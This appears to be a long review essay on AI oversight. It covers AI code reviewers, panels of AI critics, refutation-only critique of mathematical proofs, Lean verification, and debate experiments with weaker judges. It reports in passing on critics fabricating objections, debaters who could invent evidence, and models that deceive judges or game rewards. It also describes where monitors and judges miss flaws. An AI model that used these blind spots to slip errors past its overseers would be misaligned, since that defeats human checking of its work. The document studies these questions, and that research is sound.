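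The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's Codex writes by itself, and programmers change the code in response to 46% of those comments. These figures show that many of the comments are useful, but not how many bugs are in the other 64% of changes. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that people had already begun to do so. She also said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. Some comments that people judge to be false alarms may therefore be correct.

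### Do different critics make the same mistakes?

A panel's value depends on whether its members miss different flaws. Ebadian and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) on their 1,858 pairs of designs. All three failed on 290 pairs, meaning that each picked the flawed design in at least one of the two orders. Some of these failures were due to errors in the benchmark, since human reviewers judged only 66% of the flaws they checked in this group to be valid.

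After a similar correction for the other pairs, about 1,600 valid flaws remain, and all three models failed on roughly 190 of them, or 12%. The models' average failure rate was about 26%. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on at most 29 flaws.

Removing the easy pairs probably inflated the 12%, and newer models may catch some of these flaws. But 12% is more than twice the 5% blind spot in the hospital's earlier calculation. If a tenth of conclusions are flawed and a panel can't detect 12% of the flaws, at least 1.3% of the conclusions it accepts will be flawed, no matter how many critics with the same blind spot join it. That is too high for the hospital, which required a risk below 1% even with a pharmacist rechecking every dose.

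More effort from closely related models may not help either. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, three Claude models each reviewed two particular wrong patches at three levels of effort and approved them in all 18 reviews. Agarwal cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which found that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More capable models made more similar errors. If that also holds for critics, replacing every member of a panel with a stronger model would improve each critic but make the panel less diverse.

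Reviewers who all agree can still be wrong, whether they accept a flaw or dismiss it. During Agarwal's search, reviewers unanimously dismissed a real bug in lcms2, a library that handles colours in images. They believed that triggering it would take a 174-megabyte file, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the bug exploitable, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that could trigger it. This different task exposed an error that further votes on the same question had missed. The bug later received an official vulnerability number.

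Using models from different companies also helped. After Claude agents approved 19 fixes to the libfuse library, OpenAI's Codex found errors in three of them and three bugs the agents had missed. Across the whole search, however, this last check by another company's model removed only about 5 of the roughly 135 proposed flaws that the process rejected, and earlier stages removed most of the others. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way and did not measure how many real bugs the process rejected, so these results are examples and can't be treated as rates.

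Larger panels also raise more false alarms. If three critics each object to 15% of sound conclusions, and do so independently, 39% of sound conclusions will draw at least one objection. Requiring the critics to agree would remove many of these false alarms, but it would also discard any real flaw that only one critic can see. A judge who can test each objection doesn't need the critics to agree, and can accept a well-supported objection that only one of them raised.

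OpenAI's Codex both writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that this weakens the review. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's code and 53% of its comments on human code, which they considered similar enough to conclude that the reviewer was about as effective on both. In a separate test on known issues, however, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the issues in human code than in Codex's code.

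An earlier AI reviewer raised the known issues in that test, and people then confirmed them. A flaw that both this reviewer and its successor miss would therefore not be in the test. To estimate how often both reviewers miss the same flaw, an overseer needs flaws found in some other way, such as through failures in use or a formal proof.

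## What has critique achieved with mathematical proofs?

Mathematical proofs are the best available test of refutation-only critique. Critics discuss them in ordinary language, as they would any other long argument, but experts can later settle whether an objection was right by working through the disputed step, or a computer can check a version of the proof written in Lean. Critique by people also has a good record in mathematics. Reviewers found a gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993, and he needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. The theorem was true, so the reviewers had refuted his argument but not his conclusion. Experiments with AI critics likewise test the proof rather than the conclusion.

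### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

One review often misses an error, so an overseer might ask for several and reject the proof if any of them reports an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Suppose a review has a 30% chance of noticing a certain error. With seven independent reviews, at least one notices it 92% of the time, but a majority notices it only 13% of the time. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference. However, adding reviews also produces more false alarms.

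In the most efficient version of the method, a model reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it reports an error. Huang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Compared with a single review, it raised the detection rate from about 66% to 82% but lowered the share of sound proofs that the model accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

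Some of the lost proofs were not sound after all. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. In ten, the model had found a critical error the graders had missed. Of its other ten objections, six were minor and four were nonsense. If those 20 are typical, the method lost about 8% of the sound proofs instead of 15%. With a much weaker model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 such objections were nonsense, so the method suits only critics whose objections are usually right.

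Expert labels were also wrong in another test set. Mathematicians had checked 200 competition solutions step by step and passed 42, but a later team found flaws in five of those. One of the five concerned a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution included the false claim that every cut must then run all the way across the original rectangle. A counterexample is a square cut into a top half and a bottom half, with only the bottom half divided by a vertical line. That line stops in the middle of the square, and no three pieces share a corner.

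Telling a critic to hunt harder for errors also makes it reject sound proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, developed 12 prompts that each told a model to look for errors in a different way. With these prompts, the model rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. Yet even with the strictest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", the model's objection matched the known error in only 108 of 140 flawed proofs.

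They also found that the model often missed errors because, when a proof skipped a necessary step, it supplied the missing argument itself and then approved the result. One of the 12 prompts makes use of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof first and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

The 12 prompts together caught nearly all the errors, though no single prompt caught them all. To limit false alarms, Naik and colleagues combined general and specialised prompts into a panel of 12 reviews and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. For small models, this raised the average of the error detection rate and the acceptance rate for sound proofs by up to 9.1 percentage points. A proof can pass the panel despite four objections, whereas pessimistic verification rejects a proof after one. Neither method checks whether the objections are correct.

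### Checking each objection

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVERIFY, a Stanford system that checks mathematical proofs. It is designed for problems where sound proofs are rare and experts have little time to read. The system uses refutation-only critique, with an AI as both critic and judge.

1. A model splits the proof in two and then splits each half again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces, counting the whole proof.
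2. For each piece, the critic lists possible errors, or none. It can see the whole proof while it does so.
3. The judge considers one proposed error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor, or substantial, meaning serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one of the proposed errors received. OSVERIFY rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold t.

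In symbols, where e ranges over the proposed errors,

score = max over e of P(judge calls e substantial), and reject if score ≥ t

Suppose the critic proposes three errors, which receive 2, 5 and 15 votes out of 16. The score is the highest share, 15/16, so a threshold of 15/16 rejects the proof. Weak objections do not accumulate, so a hundred with five votes each would leave the score at 5/16. If the critic proposes no errors, the score is zero and the proof passes.

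The overseer sets the threshold by deciding how many sound proofs it is willing to reject. Nie and colleagues therefore compare methods by their detection rates at the same false refutation rate. With that rate limited to 5% and the open model gpt-oss-120b in both roles, the detection rates were as follows:

| Flawed proofs from | Voting on whole proofs | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with a specially trained judge |
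|---|---|---|---|
| The Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Several recent competitions | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

The first and third comparisons exclude pessimistic verification with 16 reviews because it rejected more than 10% of the sound proofs.

About 40% of the flawed research proofs still passed OSVERIFY, and the figure was the same when GPT-5-mini replaced gpt-oss-120b. Nie and colleagues chose weak models on purpose, to imitate problems beyond the critics' abilities. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably catch more of these errors, but they also attempt harder problems.

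The test sets were small. The research set had only 35 sound proofs, so under a 5% limit the process could wrongly reject only one. Even with one wrong rejection in 35, its underlying false refutation rate could be as high as 13%. Nie and colleagues also chose most thresholds using the same proofs on which they measured detection rates. When they instead set the threshold on 100 other Putnam solutions, OSVERIFY rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs and 2 of 50 sound ones, so the Putnam result does not depend on a favourable choice of threshold.

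OSVERIFY's advantage supports the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one. When gpt-oss-120b scored whole research proofs, it rated a flawed proof below a sound one 68% of the time. When it scored individual objections, it rated a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. A stronger AI model decided which errors were substantial, so the 90% figure depends on that model's judgement.

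Extra computation helped only up to a point. Raising the number of whole-proof votes from 16 to 64 barely changed the detection rate, and splitting proofs more finely than quarters added little. On the set of recent competitions, the judge already confirmed nearly every real error the critic proposed. The remaining 15% of flawed proofs passed because the critic had not proposed the error that would have refuted them, so a better judge would not have caught them.

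### When most candidates are wrong

An AI can produce candidate proofs far faster than experts can read them, and on hard problems nearly all of the candidates may be wrong. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of accepted candidates an expert has to read for each sound one. With q for the share of candidates that are flawed, d for the detection rate and f for the false refutation rate, it is

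1 + q(1 − d) / [(1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose an AI writes 10,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are sound. If critique rejects 90% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, 990 flawed proofs and 95 sound ones pass. About 91% of the proofs that pass are then flawed, and experts must read about 11 of the passing proofs for each sound one they find.

| Sound candidates | Detection rate | Proofs read per sound one | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
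|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 42.7 | 98% |
| 1% | 90% | 11.4 | 91% |
| 1% | 99% | 2.0 | 51% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.9 | 49% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.1 | 10% |

(The false refutation rate is 5% in every row.)

This saves the experts a lot of reading, since without critique they would have to read 100 candidates for each sound one. But anyone who used the accepted proofs without reading them would be wrong nine times out of ten. If only 1% of candidates are sound, critique has to reject 99.99% of the flawed ones to keep wrong proofs below 1% of those accepted. Improving the author can help more than improving the critic. With a detection rate of 90%, raising the share of sound candidates from 1% to 50% cuts the share of accepted proofs that are wrong from 91% to 10%.

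Nie and colleagues also hold that AI can widen the search for results, but that human experts remain essential for establishing that a result is valid.

### Research papers and open conjectures

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVERIFY with the strongest commercial models on 11 recent OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision.

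This is the clearest success so far for AI critics of research mathematics, but it gives no false refutation rate, because all 11 papers turned out to contain mistakes.

A second case concerns the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Mathematicians put a draft proof through 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. OSVERIFY then found a mistake that all 12 rounds and the human readers had missed.

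OSVERIFY has also helped to find proofs. Nie and colleagues connected it to an AI problem-solver working on relative Langlands duality, which is part of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. The solver wrote proofs, and OSVERIFY rejected them until it found no substantial objections. Together, the two systems proved three open statements. One is that multiplication in a certain algebra gives the same result in either order. Another had previously been proved only under additional assumptions.

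OSVERIFY passed the final proofs, and experts then examined and confirmed them. No formal proof checker was used. Three proofs that survived critique were therefore correct, each on a previously unsolved problem. Three successes are too few to estimate how often a proof that passes is wrong, and it was the experts' reading that established the results.

### Critics inside a proof search

When critics work inside a longer search, later attempts build on their reports, so mistakes in handling those reports can spread. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) traced every model call in a system that spent 186 hours on an open problem about communication. The problem is to find what fraction of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians know only that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

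The system accepted a proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. It sent them 12 attempts and accepted none. But in 10 cases Claude's review had failed for technical reasons, and the system recorded each failure as a rejection, so it could not have accepted a correct proof in those cases. Nothing in its output revealed the problem.

A similar fault would be more dangerous in refutation-only critique. If a critic crashes and reports nothing, the judge sees no refutation and accepts the conclusion. An overseer therefore has to check whether a critic that reported no flaw finished looking for one.

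Three times, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected. All three attempts gave exactly 2/3 as the answer, and Gemini called one of them rigorous and complete. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution each time. No expert has judged the three attempts, so GPT may have been wrong, but the problem is still open.

The system also kept a library of lemmas, small results that later attempts can reuse. It collected them from both proofs and critics' reviews, and 24 of the 93 lemmas came from reviews of rejected attempts. One reads, "From the equation p = 1/2 - p/6, it follows that p = 3/7". The arithmetic is right, but a critic's calculation may hold only under an assumption from the proof under review. The system stored the lemma without that context, so it looked like an established fact about the problem.

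Of the 1,469 answers the library gave to later attempts, 174 cited at least one lemma that came from a refutation. The system judged the author's proofs before accepting them but did not check the critics' statements, so a critic's mistake could have entered the library the same way. Xu and colleagues measured how often the lemmas reached later attempts but not whether they did any harm. They suggest labelling each such lemma with the argument it was meant to refute, or leaving reviews out of the library altogether.

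### What a machine check adds

Lean removes most of this uncertainty for the proofs it can check, with a detection rate of practically 1. Its kernel, a small core program, tests every step, and other programs can test the same proof independently, as Lean's chief architect explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026).

It falls short of 1 only because the kernel can have bugs. In the summer of 2026, one such bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026). A second checker with different code makes such a bug less likely to go unnoticed.

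OpenAI's largest release of mathematics shows the difference between machine-checked proofs and proofs that have only survived review. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean by late November.

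OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more to repair proofs and correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI had found the problems in an internal audit, so critique was still finding errors after publication.

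The 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the 722, are only those in which somebody had found an error within about a day. OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the 722 to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That list would help readers estimate q, the share of the model's proofs that are flawed, which they need to interpret a clean review.

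Reading the unchecked manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, asked the model GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and its output described the manuscript as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Under refutation-only critique, that verdict would count only if it came with a specific error. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had done something close to that with an earlier set, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every result came with a Lean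 proof.

The main argument for relying on critique has been that formal proof takes too much work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) explains that research proofs use ideas that formal libraries do not yet contain, and that translating such a proof into Lean could take experts months or years. The paper proposes a compromise in which a model rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. An AI critic checks each module separately.

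In one olympiad solution, an early lemma was that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The critic caught the substitution because the module containing that step had to state its premise. The method found more errors in research papers than direct review, with fewer false alarms. But a model can change a proof's meaning when rewriting it.

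Formal proofs have since become much easier to produce. The most striking example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups, much as primes make up whole numbers. The theorem lists every finite simple group. According to Scientific American, its proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

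Hardly anyone could read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, so mathematicians had to rely on one another. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat the classification as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap that nobody closed until 2004. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof, and proposed it as a challenge for AI.

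In October 2026 Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalized the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Decades of expert criticism had therefore left errors in the written proof, although the theorem was correct. Trust in the theorem was still better founded than trust in the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been, because specialists had an argument to check and repair, not just a record of failed attempts to refute the claim.

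The libraries of formalised mathematics are also growing. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom has translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. New results in those fields will be easier to formalise when the definitions and theorems they use are already in the library. An overseer who accepts a mathematical claim because it survived critique will increasingly have to explain why nobody had a machine check it.

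### Whether the formal statement means what was intended

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to decide whether that statement means what people think it means. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguishes translating a statement from translating its proof, and warns that a proof can pass the machine check but prove the wrong theorem.

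The classification of finite simple groups is a good example because its statement depends on so many definitions. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Van Doorn (2019) stated it in Lean in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, years before anyone had formalised its proof. The Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly only if it defines the families and the exceptions correctly.

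A formal proof would expose some mistakes in those definitions. If the list left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem would become easier to prove. If the definition of "sporadic" applied to every group, for example, Lean would accept a one-line proof. A machine check therefore would not detect that a statement is weaker than intended.

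The assumptions need checking as well. Van Doorn wanted to state results without proving them, so he added an axiom that proves any statement. That was reasonable for his purpose, and he declared it openly. But Lean's acceptance of a file containing such an axiom is, alone, no evidence that the file's theorems are true. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so readers can easily check for this problem.

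Verifying software can establish much less than a reader might assume. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to write simple programs in Dafny, a language whose checker can prove that a program meets its specification. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs in one set of tasks. Of these, 94.7% stated no condition that the result had to meet, and only 1.9% stated one that referred to a separately defined specification. The method they were reproducing did not require such conditions, so the programs were not necessarily wrong.

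A specification can also be too weak, as with the dosing program that always gives a dose of zero. Vempaty and colleagues then used a stricter system that required every program to satisfy a separate specification. On two sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The tests may contain mistakes, but many of the failures most likely occurred because the specifications did not capture what the tasks required.

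Refutation-only critique can help here, because a formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, but the theorem fits on one. A separate program confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the one mathematicians had written for Lean's public library before the proof existed. Critics could read that line, look up its few definitions and search for a case where the formal claim differs from the intended one, without having to read the proof.

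## Do critique and debate help a weaker judge?

A critic's report is useful only if the judge can tell that it is right. If critics report 80% of flaws and the judge upholds 70% of the correct reports, the process rejects only 56% of flawed conclusions. In the dosing example, the judge can enter the newborn's record into the program and see the double dose. Without such a test, the judge has to choose between a critic who claims there is a flaw and an author who denies it, both of whom may understand the program better than the judge.

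### Judges who lack information

Researchers study this situation by using questions whose answers they know and putting the judge at a disadvantage. The judge may be a weaker model than the debaters, or a person who has not read a document that the debaters have read. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, the judge picks an answer, and the researchers count how often the judge is right.

That score has to be compared with a baseline, and the simplest is the judge answering alone. Another is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is wrong half the time. This baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who always believes the adviser will be right only 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that, in practice, an overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If the model is right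 far more than half the time, trusting the answer it chooses for itself is a tougher baseline.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the judges chose correctly this often:

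| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for instance by having them submit the most convincing of several drafts. Model judges became more accurate in debates, because the added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. The judges became less accurate when they heard from a single adviser.

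The debaters could quote from the story, and a software tool showed the judge which quotes were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, a dishonest debater could have made up its own version of the story. Some of the benefit therefore came from showing judges evidence they had not seen. The hospital, by contrast, already has all the code and needs help understanding it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge alone when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, though a judge who could read the article did better still. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge alone.

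Kenton and colleagues then let the AI choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at spotting wrong answers and only a little worse at recognising right ones.

### Judges who lack skill

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. Their formal paper is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the 2026 study in which critics fabricated objections to correct code. One model answered a programming-contest problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it critiqued the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer. For comparison, the judge heard only the answering model defending an answer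 it had chosen.

The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Debate added 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models and made no detectable difference for the other two. On the programming problems, giving the judge a second adviser instead of a critic did not have the same effect.

In one case where a critic helped, the task was to build a tree from n points whose branch sizes add up to a requested total, where a point's branch is the point and everything below it. With three points the total is at least 5, but the author's program would try to build a tree for a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement, all of which worked, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge confirmed it, tried three points with a total of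 3, and rejected the program.

Another pair of models failed on a simpler objection. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence.

In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critics in the other pairs were no better at this than their judges, who tended to summarise the objection without testing it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. In all five pairs the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help. Because there were only five pairs, and the critic's advantage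 over the judge appeared together with the judge's checking, the study cannot show which matters more.

The benefit shrinks as the judge's ability approaches the critic's. When Elasky and colleagues replaced one judge with a model as strong as the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3, because the new judge did well without help. The critic's ability also seems to limit how well the judge can do. Judges that benefited scored within 3 points of the critic, so they usually missed the flaws that the critic missed.

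Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that benefited, once the judge had a specific objection to test, further argument between the author and critic changed at most 6% of verdicts and made the judges no more accurate. This favours refutation-only critique over longer debates. A very weak judge may need more help, though. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened judge who also read the author's rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a normal judge who read only the critic's reply.

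Telling the judge to be sceptical does not replace a good critic. The judges' original instructions warned them that authors are biased and told them to trace the code themselves. In some cases the judge invented a bug in correct code, overruling an author and a critic who had both correctly said it worked. Removing the warnings made one judge much better at assessing answers without a critic, which reduced that pair's gain from debate to 7 points. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse.

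These measurements also depend on the answer key. In an earlier experiment by the same group, judges approved 90% of the programs marked wrong when they saw a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this largely to faulty tests. One problem required a list of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's agreement was counted as an error. The researchers' audit found problems in 57% of the tasks.

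### Average accuracy and errors among accepted answers

A method can raise a judge's average accuracy without making it safer to act on the answers the judge accepts, because average accuracy also counts the judge's rejections. The hospital needs to know p, the chance that a program the judge accepted is flawed.

The two can diverge, as in one of the pairs that benefited from debate. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 119 logic puzzles, getting 72 right and 47 wrong, and the older Opus 4.5 judged the answers. The figures below follow from the error rates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

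| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 63% | 47 of 72 | 19 of 47 | 29% |
| The answer and the author's defence | 70% | 69 of 72 | 33 of 47 | 32% |
| The answer, the author's defence and a critic | 81% | 71 of 72 | 22 of 47 | 24% |

Hearing the author's defence made the judge more accurate on average, but the judge also accepted 14 more wrong answers. With a critic as well, accuracy was 18 points higher than when the judge saw only the answer. Yet the judge still accepted 22 wrong answers instead of 19. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell because the judge accepted many more right ones, not because it caught more errors. (With so few puzzles, the smaller differences may be due to chance.)

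In the other two pairs that benefited, adding a critic to the author's defence cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 23% to 12% in one and from 19% to 11% in the other. Even 11% is more than ten times the error rate the hospital could tolerate with a pharmacist rechecking every dose.

A method can also make accepted answers safer while lowering average accuracy. Suppose an AI's answers are right 90% of the time. If every answer is accepted, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. A judge who correctly classifies 88% of both the right and the wrong answers is only 88% accurate overall, but just 1.5% of the answers this judge accepts are wrong. The judge also rejects 12% of the right answers.

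Judges can reduce the error rate further by declining to decide when they are unsure. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study stated how confident they were. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges answered 94% of those correctly. An overseer who can leave a third of the questions unanswered would therefore halve the error rate, from 12% to 6%.

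### Confirmation bias

In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges had no reason to expect one side to be right more often than the other. In refutation-only critique, the judge knows which conclusion is under review and may know that its author is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in that position. Participants answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, and were told that an AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three quarters of the questions.

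In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older OpenAI model. They gave the right answer 71% of the time and would have done better by trusting the model. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not make them significantly more accurate overall, but they did better than the others on the questions the AI had got wrong.

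Average accuracy again doesn't show one benefit, which is that participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. By these figures, about 20% of the AI answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 25% if they had accepted everything. But in 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so participants did not have to catch the error. In 40 others, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that was wrong but consistent, or good at deception.

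In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw an answer from GPT-4 and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and even when they earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for *any* claim in the AI's argument may have made people more confident in its conclusion. An argument for a false conclusion can contain many true statements, and confirming them does not test the wrong step.

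Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. They got 73% right, and those without the list got 74%. Ten other people who never saw an AI answer got 73% right, and the best two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment.

Earlier work was more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. A possible explanation is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that works only while people know things the model does not.

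These results do not show that critique fails in general. The study by Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help, on questions with two possible answers. They acknowledge that some participants may have lacked motivation, and experts considered only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions useful. Still, Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than hearing a modern frontier model argue for its own answer.

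### Debaters who do not believe what they argue

Debate relies on honest arguments being more convincing than dishonest ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, pointed out that earlier experiments had treated defending a wrong answer as lying. But a model that believes the wrong answer may defend it as well as an opponent defends the truth. The researchers recorded which side four models consistently took on 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, then had the models argue both sides with a weaker model as judge.

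The models won more often when they argued for the side they had taken. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. How well an objection is written is therefore a poor guide to whether the critic believes it. The judge also favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns.

The advantage of sincerity may be smaller than it looks. When the debaters argued simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, they would have won more often when sincere even if sincerity did not improve their arguments. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could not show whether sincere debaters lead judges to the truth.

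### Reviewers who seldom see an error

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the answers were wrong. A hospital with a good AI author would encounter far fewer flaws, and people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, warned that this could affect people who look for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one mock baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed was four times as large when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in half. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar pattern in a game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%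 of the time.

Experience does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

A judge's score on a test set full of errors may therefore be too optimistic. Suppose a judge misses 10% of flaws when half of all conclusions are flawed, but 40% when only 1% are. Someone who assumed the 10% miss rate still held in the second case would expect about 0.1% of accepted conclusions to be flawed, when the actual figure would be about 0.4%.

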